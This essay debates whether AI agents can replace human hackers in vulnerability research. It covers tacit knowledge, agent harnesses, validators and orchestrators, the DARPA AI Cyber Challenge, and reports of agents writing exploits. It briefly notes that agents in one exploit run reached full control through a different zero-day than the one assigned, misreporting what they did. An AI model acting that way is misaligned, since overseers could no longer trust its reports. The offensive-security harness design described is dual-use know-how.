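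The number of possible combinations counts both for and against this argument. If a field has 200 well-known ideas, they form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Every idea may be in print when the useful combination of them is not, much as Polanyi's learner can master the fragments of a skill and still lack the knack. An agent can try far more combinations than a person, and devansh thinks it useful that five runs of the same model may follow five different hypotheses, but an agent still can't try every combination.

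For that reason devansh thinks that simply asking a model to find flaws in a program is a terrible instruction. The model does much better when told what an attacker would want, which assumptions matter, which code looks frightening and what has gone wrong before. Happe and Cito's testers described much of this when asked about their intuition, and here a person still supplies it. Carlini got good results with far less direction, although starting the model from a different file each time gave it somewhere to begin. The two agree that models can connect familiar ideas, but disagree on how much help models need in deciding where to look.

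*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 post on the website of Mathias Payer, a security researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, attributes the models' skill to countless CTF write-ups, research papers on exploitation and conference talks. Hackers have explained much of their craft in public, so language models have had plenty of text to learn from.

The post also gives feedback much of the credit. In 2025, people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report any flaws, and most of the reports were useless. An agent can run the program, see that an idea has failed and try again. This makes it good at overcoming defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious. On this account, models learned the techniques from the write-ups and can use trial and error to fill in some of what the write-ups omit.

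### The Bitter Lesson

Ptacek also appeals to the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it, but progress then stalls until a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Twenty years later, the successful Go programs also relied on search, along with learning by playing against themselves.

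The lesson closely fits one part of Ptacek's case. Ptacek had looked forward to agents with all kinds of specialised analysis tools, and was surprised that Carlini got so far without them. Carlini gave another example on the podcast. A model scored about 40% on a science-related benchmark with the harness built for the test, and about 92% when Carlini replaced that with a general coding harness. Carlini gave the figures from memory and the benchmark had nothing to do with hacking, but the result follows the pattern Sutton described, in which carefully designed help ends up restricting the model.

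Sutton's lesson fits less well with the claim that models know every published bug class. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. When Patel asked him about this in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he replied that language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Rogers (2026) calls this the lesson's "human knowledge loophole".

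How far Ptacek's conclusion applies depends partly on whether models learn hacking from text or by trial and error. A model that learns from text should be worse at techniques nobody has written down, and one of the veterans Ptacek consulted objected that there are many of these. Trial and error has no such limit in principle. Current models learn in both ways, so Sutton's essay isn't enough to determine which matters more in hacking.

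### The forecasts and the months since

Some of Ptacek's premises were based on observation when the essay appeared. Bug classes were well documented, experts neglected dull targets, and agents had begun to find real flaws in large numbers. The premise that boring findings are important also came from observation, though mostly from one career. The claims about what models "know" were inferred from their output.

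Ptacek predicted that within a few months agents would drastically change how people develop exploits and what that costs, and that they would eventually replace most human vulnerability research. Models were still weak at exploitation at the time. Carlini's model had written a working exploit for a Firefox flaw only once or twice in about 500 attempts, and he thought people could still do it much better and faster.

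By autumn, far more flaws were being found. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a comment that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. The figure comes from a social media post, but the attention thesis does predict such a surge. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reported that flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. That may partly reflect what people ask agents to look for.

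The forecast about exploits came true in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers using an OpenAI model turned a two-year-old PHP bug into working exploits in two weeks. The flaws could affect 70% of websites. Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took sites offline on 21 October.

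This success is hard to explain with the attention thesis, because PHP is well known and the bug had already stumped human developers. Perhaps they never had two weeks to spend on it. If they did, the exploits probably took some insight, and models can contribute more than attention. People worked with the model throughout, so the result doesn't show who had the decisive ideas, or that agents have replaced human researchers.

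An incident from the summer helps a little to separate the two possibilities. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted a programmer whose agents found a flaw before its fix was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Mattei and colleagues' beginners also needed a hint to make progress, but most of them struggled to use it. The agents could evidently get from a hint to a flaw by themselves. But they already knew from a rumour that there was something to find and roughly what it was, which a researcher starting from nothing has to guess.

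## The view that the unwritten part stays with people

Before publishing *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek spent a week discussing its forecast with veteran vulnerability researchers. None of them disagreed with its direction, but two thought it left something out. Their objections, and arguments others have made since, form the case that models will take over what hackers have written down and people will keep the rest.

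### Techniques nobody has written down

One of the veterans, whom Ptacek doesn't name but calls the smartest vulnerability researcher they know, expects agents to produce working zero-days in practically everything. The researcher thinks these will be variations on well-documented themes, however. Many techniques aren't documented, and nobody knew at the time whether agents could reproduce them. Carlini's remark that none of his model's reports contained a surprising move fits this objection.

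*Teaching the Mapmakers* (2026), by NCC Group consultant Steven van der Baan, tries to explain the gaps in the written record. It points out that bug bounty programmes mostly pay for flaws that a stranger can demonstrate quickly to someone who barely knows the application. Public databases list flaws in named versions of named products. If three teams build a shop's checkout over four years and their discounts combine in a way nobody intended, the flaw will probably appear in neither bounty reports nor public databases.

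The gaps in the published material may grow. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks, expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups, because anything hackers publish can end up in a model. Some conference speakers already describe a technique without releasing the code. But an AI company could hire someone who knows these secrets, so Fussell's argument is a reason to expect delay rather than a permanent limit. Van der Baan also wants testers to record their reasoning so that later tools can learn from it, which would be pointless if nobody could write it down.

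NCC Group's *What the 13% Looks Like* goes further and describes a "structural ceiling": nobody can train a model on a technique that hasn't been invented yet. Its example is a set of web attacks that the researcher James Kettle presented in 2025. This is true, but Kettle couldn't read about those attacks beforehand either. The argument also needs the premise that only people can use published work to discover what hasn't been published.

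That premise looks weaker now than it did in the spring. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an October run in which agents attacked the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen. Outside specialists in kernel exploitation hadn't seen them either.

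OpenAI kept the details secret for safety reasons, so other researchers can't judge how far the ten techniques depart from published ones. Some may be variations on familiar themes, as Ptacek's friend predicted. The result also doesn't show that the agents rediscovered any expert's private methods. But agents may not need an expert's unwritten tricks if they can find other ways into a computer.

### Several walls instead of one

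Ptacek's other critic, an old friend at a large vendor, thought exploitation would stay difficult even after agents had made flaws easy to find. Modern systems have several layers of defence. Someone who takes over the part of a browser that draws web pages is still inside a sandbox, a restricted area where a program can reach very little. Getting out takes another flaw, and getting past the operating system's own barriers may take a third. The friend also expected agents to depend heavily on specialised tools for analysing programs, which would give the advantage to people who know how to use them.

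Ptacek replied that to an agent, four layers are the same problem four times over. Whether this is right depends on whether the attacker can tell when each layer has been beaten. If one attempt in ten gets through each layer, an attacker who has to beat all four in a single blind attempt will succeed about once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who can confirm each success before starting on the next layer needs ten tries per layer on average, or 40 in all. Researchers with their own copy of a system can usually do this. The objection is much stronger when an attacker gets no sign of partial success, or when a layer has no usable flaw and more attempts can't help.

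The evidence since then mostly favours Ptacek. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. OpenAI's agents produced exploits for machines with the standard protections of an ordinary Linux system switched on, for about $1,280 each. But these exploits only had to get from an ordinary account to full control, which is one of several barriers in a full attack.

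People still contributed to some of the hardest cases. The security firm Calif used Mythos Preview against Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is designed to stop attackers from exploiting memory flaws. According to the vendor Penligent, Calif said that the model had helped throughout, but that the flaws belonged to known bug classes and getting past the defence had still required human expertise. In August, PentesterLab (2026) described another Calif project, in which an OpenAI coding agent greatly sped up the work of turning a limited foothold in WordPress into full control of a server, but a person still had to know what should be possible next.

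Knowing what should be possible next is a good example of the judgment that, on this view, will stay with people. But Calif's researchers were there to supply that judgment, so neither project shows what the agents would have done without them. In OpenAI's run, agents developed the exploits and people reviewed the results. The review was necessary because, in an early run, 20 of 200 claimed successes had reached full control through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use.

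### Different pasts and shared blind spots

Wilson's interviews suggest that hackers notice different things because they have had different careers. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), Kara Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, argues that models lack this variety. When everyone relies on the same few models, everyone has the same blind spots. She writes that running one model a hundred times gives "variations of one kind", whereas thousands of independent researchers have starting points that no model shares.

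*The Symmetry Problem* (Van der Baan, 2026) adds that attackers and defenders now use AI trained on the same public record, so neither side looks at the flaws missing from that record. The essay cites success rates of about 87% on known flaws and 13% under realistic conditions, taken from a website's comparison of testing tools, and attributes the gap to training data. But realistic targets are also larger, messier and harder for people, so the gap can't show that missing training data is the cause.

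Models from different companies found mostly different flaws in a test that the security company Echo ran in November, which suggests that they don't share most of their blind spots. As Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai the same three open-source projects, search procedure and checks. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

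This is awkward for Sprague, but it doesn't refute the argument. The models may have differed only because each sampled a small part of a large pool, in which case a second run of the same model might have differed just as much. They could also all have missed the same flaws. Ecologists have a way to estimate how many species a survey overlooked from how many turned up in only one or two samples. For three samples, the estimate is

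missed ≈ (2/3) × (found once)² / (2 × found twice)

With Echo's numbers, this gives (2/3) × 100² / 40, or about 167 issues that no model found. The estimate tends to be too low when the samples tend to miss the same issues, and it treats every potential issue as real. Echo's study did not include human hunters, so it can't show whether they would have found the issues the models missed.

Sprague points out that HackerOne paid researchers more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, and argues that payouts would be falling if AI were replacing them. But in a November interview (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*), Sprague said that HackerOne also pays for findings made with AI, and that 85% of the researchers it surveyed were building their AI skills. The payouts therefore include what people earn both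 with and without models, but they are still some evidence that people add something worth paying for. Sprague declined to say how long people's advantage would last.

### Asking why

Another argument is that instinct involves curiosity as well as recognition. In a post about "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it), Bugcrowd argues that models match patterns but can't ask why or decide which small signal is worth pursuing. Bugcrowd first says that AI can't do this "right now" but ends by saying it never will, and gives no reason for the stronger claim.

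The argument is most convincing for business logic flaws, where each part of a program works as written but the parts together allow something the owner never wanted. Suppose an arcade sells a toy for 100 tickets, takes 10% off on Tuesdays and always refunds the full 100. A visitor can buy the toy on Tuesday, return it on Wednesday and gain ten tickets. The code contains no error of the kind that bug classes describe, so to recognise the flaw, somebody has to ask what the discount and the refund are for.

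Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne whom van der Baan quotes, called such flaws very hard for AI to find because it has to understand what the application is meant to do. In the 2026 survey that Sprague described, 72% of researchers named business logic as their fastest-growing category. The survey shows where researchers think they can still earn money, but it doesn't measure how often a model given the same application would find the same flaws.

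Much of what a tester needs to know about intent isn't tacit, either. The arcade's owner could explain the refund policy in a minute, and a human tester who has never worked in an arcade would need the same explanation. A model has also been trained on a great deal of text about shops, discounts and people who abuse refunds. The harder cases involve purposes that only a few employees know and nobody thinks to mention. In those cases, a person who can visit the office and chat with staff has an advantage, though that advantage comes as much from access as from instinct.

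Ordinary flaws may need less human curiosity than Bugcrowd suggests. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. Someone so new to the work can't have supplied much of a hacker's instinct. This is evidence against the claim that a hunch always has to come from an experienced person, though one success on a plugin doesn't show how models would do on the refund problem.

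### Hardware and the hands

Axel York Poschmann of the cryptography company PQShield thinks AI will transform the search for software flaws but help much less with hardware. His example in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, published in August, is side-channel analysis, which recovers secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or power consumption. For instance, a passcode checker that stops at the first wrong digit takes slightly longer when the first digit is right. Language models are good at connecting information across millions of lines of code, but the difficulty in side-channel analysis is extracting a faint signal from measurements.

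Poschmann says that specialists already do this with structured data and statistics, and expects AI to bring only incremental gains. That description partly undermines the conclusion, because computers are well suited to such work and an agent can often check its own results by testing whether a recovered key unlocks the data. The article doesn't compare specialists with agents.

A better argument for this view is that laboratory work requires somebody to place the probe over the right part of a chip and realise when a strange reading comes from a loose cable. The Glasgow physicists had trouble with such work even with an expert in the room. Collins would call some of this skill somatic knowledge, and a model that has only read about probes probably lacks it. But if a laboratory lets an agent move the probe and see the new reading, the agent can practise too.

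### What the trust survey measured

In June, *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a survey result that seems to show that the profession favours human testers. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests by human testers, sponsored the survey. It covered 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees, according to *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026).

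A well-known survey figure fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* describes it as the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes it as support for full automation "as a preferred approach", and its public summary doesn't give the wording of the question. Relying on automation, preferring it and trusting it are different. A manager may trust an AI tool with most of the work and still want a person to check the results, and 47% of the respondents preferred a mixture.

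A fall of 20 points in samples of about 450 is too large to be chance, so opinion probably shifted, provided that Cobalt asked similar people the same question both times. The survey also found that 78% had known automated tools to miss flaws, but without the equivalent figure for human testers, this is weak evidence about who misses more. In another survey, *State of AI in Pentesting*, 51% said that logic flaws, faulty access controls and flaws involving several steps were often or always missed. This result appeared under the heading "Manual pentesting has hit its limit".

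Survey answers can also depend on whom the sponsor asks. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* is based on a survey of 198 of the company's own testers. They rated penetration testing as a service, which Cobalt sells, above bug bounties, which HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell. The leaders of those two companies argue that a crowd finds what others miss. Surveys like these show what buyers and testers believe. To learn whether people or agents find more vulnerabilities, researchers would have to give both the same targets and count what each finds.

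### People with less to sell

Many public defenders of this view have a commercial interest in it. HackerOne, Bugcrowd, NCC Group and Cobalt all sell access to human testers. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, expects AI to play a key role in securing the internet but wrote in *Dichotomies* (2026) that "it still takes a crowd". The best evidence against the view comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models. A working exploit is easier to check than an opinion about instinct, but companies choose which results to publish.

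Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, is a more independent witness. He ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. By October his assessment had changed a good deal. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that high-quality reports were now arriving in large numbers and that AI was great at finding bugs, but "still weak at understanding security context". Many reports were correct about the code but wrong about whether the bug endangered anyone. His assessment supports the view that people are still needed to judge what a flaw means, but it also implies that machines can do most of the searching.

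Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, has moved further. He used to teach new colleagues that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment because the insight in them was scarce. He withdrew that advice in June in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), arguing that language models "are as good as almost any security researcher" and that anyone can run them. The word "almost" leaves room for a few people at the very top, where Ptacek also thought undocumented technique might still matter.

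## The view that experts' instincts can be built into the software around a model

A model that lacks an expert's judgment can still act on it if somebody builds that judgment into the harness, the software around the model. The builder watches an agent work, notices where it behaves unlike a skilled tester, puts the missing judgment into words and adds it to the harness. This is easier for experts than explaining their whole skill from memory, because they only have to recognise what is wrong with the agent's work.

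Suppose an agent testing the arcade spends three days on the flickering screen. Without changing the model, the builder could add an instruction to drop any clue that has produced nothing within an hour, a tool that tests the wiring, or a stored note that this owner's machines had loose wires last year. If the agent keeps reporting prizes that nobody can win, the builder could also add a check that rejects each report until a second agent has won the same prize.

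Some of this knowledge doesn't have to come from an expert. In July, PentesterLab (2026), which teaches people to find flaws in web applications, described a tool called Security Context. It summarises a project's past vulnerabilities and repairs for an agent to read. Happe and Cito's testers expected a repeat customer to have the same problems as last time, and the tool gives an agent similar grounds for suspicion.

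### A hackbot that gave up too soon

Two bug bounty hunters, Joseph Thacker and JD, learned how much of their own judgment they had been supplying when they left an AI agent to work without it. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) describe five months of work on an agent that searches companies' websites for flaws. Each had spent the previous year writing "skills", files of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. Thacker's covered searching widely for neglected systems, and JD's covered studying one application in depth. Both sets had already led to real findings, so the two combined them, gave the agent a list of targets and left it running overnight. By morning it had used a quarter of their tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and most of its reports were worthless.

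The skills hadn't changed, but nobody was guiding the agent any more. When it ran on their own machines, the two had constantly steered it away from dull pages, told it to retry requests and made it look harder at responses. They had left all of this out of the skills, apparently because they hadn't noticed how often they did it. Collins found similar omissions in scientists' written accounts. To see what was missing, the two began recording every command, request and conclusion.

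The records showed that the agent finished with a target in about 20 minutes. It accepted the first plausible explanation for anything odd, despite a long file of instructions on how to behave. Thacker and JD added a loop, borrowed from AI coding, that turns each result into new tasks and starts again. The agent then worked for hours, and sometimes proved in a later round that a flaw it had dismissed earlier was usable. But it also spent hours on targets with nothing to find, so they added an orchestrator, a second agent that watches the first and either moves it to another target or urges it on, for example by telling it that there is definitely a bug.

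The orchestrator has to decide when to give up on a target, which is one of the judgments that studies of testers explain least well. Thacker and JD saw the need for this decision, but instead of writing a rule for it, they left it to another model, which relied on whatever it had learned. They report that this solved both problems, but not how often the orchestrator abandoned a target that did have flaws.

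The next problem was false reports, which made up about 80% of the agent's findings. Thacker and JD noticed that people question their own ideas while hacking, but the agent did not. They added a validator, an agent that only tries to disprove findings, and the share of false ones fell to about 60%. If the validator discards no real findings, it removes about 50 of the 80 false ones in every 100 findings.

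The published results look much better than that. Thacker and JD list 126 findings from the first half of 2026, 88 of them rated high or critical, and count 112 (89%) as confirmed. Companies had accepted or were still reviewing 77 of those 112, and somebody else had reported the other 35 first. An agent that is wrong 60% of the time can't produce such a list unaided, so people presumably chose which findings to send.

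Most of the valuable flaws lay behind login pages, and at one point the agent was using 80% of its tokens trying to log in. The biggest improvement came when Thacker and JD set aside one ordinary computer to keep the accounts logged in, a change that had nothing to do with instinct. The number of critical findings then rose sharply.

PentesterLab concluded that most of the work of turning a model into a useful security researcher is in the software around it. That seems right for this project, but little of what the two added was specific to hacking. Persistence, scepticism and a sense of when to move on would improve an agent in almost any field. The hacking knowledge that was in the skills from the start hadn't been enough.

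### What gets lost on the way into instructions

The blogger windshock, who has spent 18 years finding vulnerabilities, saw human testers go wrong in a similar way. Early testers imagined how a system worked inside and tried odd things. windshock once got past a restriction on a website's upload form by applying a fact about how C stores text, although no guideline suggested it. Organisations later turned such ideas into checklists. Many testers then pasted in the prepared inputs, saw no reaction and recorded that there was no flaw. The checklists left out the reasons for trying those inputs, so testers stopped asking whether a lack of response meant that the system was safe.

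When budgets shrank, windshock's organisation divided the work by type of flaw, so that each person needed to be good at only one. windshock later did the same with agents, giving each one only the knowledge and procedures for its own area. The agents produced many findings, along with false alarms and duplicates under different names. windshock gives no counts, but found these problems simpler than getting human assessors to agree on standards.

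Dividing the work this way could miss flaws that involve several areas. In a June post, PentesterLab (2026) argued that good code review is hard to automate with a checklist because many serious flaws arise between components. For example, a reviewer should ask where else a program accepts the same login token. A builder can easily put that question into a harness. But an agent that ran this check on every value in a large program would never finish, so it still needs a sense of when the check is worthwhile.

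### Rules inferred from what experts do

These builders could supply only the judgments they noticed and could put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried to get around this limit in a study of maths tutoring, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They had a model infer experts' rules from their decisions instead of asking the experts to state them.

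Cho and colleagues used online conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Another team had earlier interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, the second of which was to acknowledge the pupil's effort.

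They then tested the guides on people who had never tutored maths. After exclusions, 456 participants each replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The gap is the expert's score minus the novice's, so a negative number means the novices scored higher.

| Guide given to the novices | Average gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any conversations | 0.48 |
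| Inferred from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Inferred from conversations, with no limit on steps | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide beat the one from interviews by about half a point, which is too much to be chance. The advantage came mainly from scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. About 60% of the replies written with the unrestricted guide began with a phrase such as "Good try". The interviewed experts had mentioned encouragement too, but their guide listed it among many options, where a novice could easily overlook it. Cho and colleagues see the result as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the model may have written clearer instructions rather than uncovered something the experts couldn't say.

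Another test provides better evidence that it learned something about teaching maths. When GPT-4o wrote its own replies using the guides, general teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the inferred guide. But replies written with the inferred guide scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 points against one set of tips and 0.6 against the other. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their scores agreed fairly well with the model's, though less well on usefulness than on caring. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, inferred guides that were no better than no guide.

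The IARPA project that recorded five experts' keystrokes during two hacking challenges closely resembles this study. Its researchers collected the right kind of evidence but did not set out to write a guide and test it on novices. Hackers' decisions would also be harder to infer than tutors', because a tutor's reply shows what the tutor decided, while a hacker who ignores a page may leave no sign of having considered it. Scoring would be easier, because researchers could count the flaws that novices or agents found with each guide.

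### Five agents with a researcher's duties

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, and a system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it. The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities.

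MLLA, one part of the team's entry, divides a security researcher's work among five agents. According to Team Atlanta's *MLLA*, one agent keeps track of where each function is defined, and another picks out the functions that handle untrusted input. In the arcade example, that second agent would pick the initials screen. A third maps which functions call which and marks dangerous operations, and a fourth judges whether each suspicious spot is a real flaw and what would trigger it. The last writes small programs that generate test inputs, checks how far the inputs get and revises the programs. The designers also put expert knowledge into the prompts, which describe what the faulty code looks like for each bug class and how to trigger the flaw (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025, *ATLANTIS*).

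According to the organisers' logs, MLLA produced 7 of the 118 inputs that passed verification (5.9%), while an ordinary fuzzer that used no language model produced 58. Team Atlanta says MLLA's seven exposed sophisticated flaws that fuzzers struggle to find. The count probably understates MLLA's contribution, because its inputs and hints also guided other parts of the system. The size of that extra contribution is unknown because the team had switched off its own detailed logging to save money. The result also doesn't show whether imitating a researcher's roles helped, because the final didn't include the same models working without those roles.

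The other finalists differed in how much they relied on experts' knowledge. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied all seven systems in *SoK*. The security firm Trail of Bits used its specialists' knowledge to break the task into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. It avoided the most powerful models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough if experts divided up the problem well. Theori, also a security company, let agents run as much of the process as possible. The table combines these descriptions with results from Kim and colleagues.

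| Team | Design | Flaws found, of 70 | Submissions marked correct | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods side by side | 43 | 91% | $29,400 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing and program analysis, with models in minor roles | 41 | 89% | $1,100 |
| Theori | Agents run most of the process | 34 | 44% | $11,500 |
| Trail of Bits | Experts fix the steps and models fill the gaps | 28 | 89% | $21,100 |

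Theori found more flaws than Trail of Bits, but more than half of its submissions were wrong, and the two finished with nearly equal scores. This fits the hackbot's history, in which the agent produced plenty of ideas but rejected too few of them. The teams differed in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner while spending very little on models, and finished sixth mainly because it repaired few of them. The rules suited fuzzing, since the organisers supplied programs for feeding in test inputs and counted a crash as proof of a flaw.

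### Whether stronger models still need the help

The finalists used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Ptacek counters that stronger models make most of this software unnecessary, as Sutton's lesson would predict. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Carlini's only addition to his file-by-file search was a second request that gave each report back to the model and asked it to verify that the flaw was exploitable. Ptacek reports a success rate of almost 100% and says anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

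The second request does the same job as the hackbot's validator, but the validator let through far more false findings. Part of the difference is probably that Carlini's model had the complete source code, while the hackbot had to test many systems from outside. Even so, Carlini's scripts contain two pieces of a good tester's judgment, to look everywhere and to doubt each result, which suggests that important expertise can fit into a few lines.

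Hackbots certainly take less work to build than they used to. In *All About Hackbots*, Thacker (2024) described almost all of them as much more than a language model. By February 2026, Thacker believed that anyone could build one with Claude Code (*AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, 2026). Over the following months, the makers of Claude Code and its rival Codex added modes that keep an agent working towards a goal, much like the loop that Thacker and JD had to add themselves. General habits such as persistence will probably continue to move into models and standard products. But better judgment doesn't give a model a customer's account or a record of a client's old problems, so somebody will still have to supply those.

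A simple harness can also beat an elaborate one. PentesterLab reported a test in which Eddie Zhang tried several ways of finding an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network management program. Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens without finding it, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware found it every time when a harness made it read the program file by file. That took 120 million tokens. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file, so in this one case thorough coverage mattered more than an expert's sense of where to look.

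Ptacek's friend at the large vendor expects two kinds of specialised tools to remain decisive, formal methods and program analysis. Formal methods prove mathematically what a program can and cannot do. For example, a proof could show that no sequence of button presses in the arcade changes the cell that holds the score, whereas an agent that reads the code and finds no such sequence may have missed one. Program analysis includes less demanding techniques, such as tracing which parts of a program an input can reach. Ptacek would be happy to be a little wrong about this, because he finds such tools the exciting part of security research.

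The AI Cyber Challenge gives the friend some support, since an ordinary fuzzer produced about half of Team Atlanta's verified inputs. But agents are learning to set up such tools themselves. PentesterLab described a project by OpenAI and Trail of Bits in which the model GPT-5.5-Cyber examined zlib, a widely used compression library. The model judged that reading such heavily reviewed code was unlikely to be productive. Within a day, it had switched to fuzzing and written test programs for about a dozen entry points. When one test caused a crash, the model worked out that the crash depended on an unrealistic condition and was unlikely to matter in practice.

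PentesterLab suggests that the same work could take a specialist weeks. The tools were essential, as supporters of this view would expect, but the model decided when to use them and how to interpret a crash. Trail of Bits has many people who can do both, so the project doesn't show what a team without that expertise would have achieved.

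## How a model could learn what nobody wrote down

GPT-5.5-Cyber stopped reading zlib's code and started fuzzing it, and it is hard to write a rule for when to make that switch. The three views of hackers' tacit knowledge differ on where a model could get this judgment. If models can only repeat what people have written, they can't learn what hackers never wrote down. But people also leave traces of their judgment in the code they write and the commands they type, and a model may be able to learn from those.

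### What the written record leaves out

The public record of hacking is very large. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that CVE, the main international catalogue of known flaws, held over 337,000 entries in March 2026 and was gaining about 248 a day. Hackers have also published many contest write-ups, papers and talks.

Much of this material is thin, despite its volume. A catalogue entry describes a flaw but rarely explains why anybody looked there. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Cisco, found that published exploit code often has incomplete logic or lacks details needed to run it. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered write-ups to train a model, many of which contained little more than a link to another website. A companion study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues,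 2025), collected 8,361 write-ups but could match them to only 150 of its 658 contest challenges.

Even good write-ups describe the lead that worked and leave out most of the others. Suppose that 300 write-ups mention an unusually slow response as the clue that led to the flaw. If hackers have followed up slow responses 400 times, the clue works three times out of four. If they have done so 30,000 times, it fails 99 times out of 100. Someone who reads all 300 write-ups can't tell which is true, because nobody published the failures. An experienced tester has seen some of those failures and may have a rough sense of the odds without having counted.

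Other knowledge is missing because people keep it secret. Contracts stop testers from publishing what they learn about a client, and a company that sells zero-days would make its product worthless by describing it publicly. People who break into computers illegally have even more reason to keep quiet. AI companies now have such secrets too, including the ten exploitation techniques that OpenAI's agents found in October.

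### Relational, bodily and collective knowledge

Most of these gaps are relational in Collins's sense, because someone could fill them by explaining what they know. A model lacks this knowledge for the same reason a newcomer does. An AI company could supply much of it by paying testers to record their work, including leads that produced nothing.

The Glasgow physicists also had to learn what to do with their hands. Hackers mostly type and read text, and an agent can send the same characters and receive the same replies. Except in hardware work with probes, agents therefore avoid an obstacle that keeps machines out of many laboratory crafts. Models may even have an advantage with Henry's limits of perception. A researcher can overlook most of the numbers on a screen, whereas a model processes every one, although it may still fail to connect them.

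Collective knowledge looks harder to learn. Collins thought that people absorb it by living in a society, and no model has worked a night shift or rushed to meet a deadline. But one of his examples is the rules of a language, and language models learned to write correct sentences largely from text that follows those rules without stating them. So writing contains enough evidence of at least one piece of collective knowledge for a machine to learn the task. Thornton would object that doing the task isn't the same as having a speaker's knowledge, but the difference matters little to a client whose system has been broken into.

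Grammar is unusually easy for a model to learn because every sentence displays it. Only a tiny share of text shows what a system administrator would find odd at three in the morning. How well a model can learn other collective knowledge probably depends on how often people's writing, code or recorded actions show it.

### A philosopher's test for tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of the rule, but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. This falls between explicit knowledge, where a program looks up the rule in a stored list, and mere conformity, where a system behaves as if it followed the rule, whatever happens inside.

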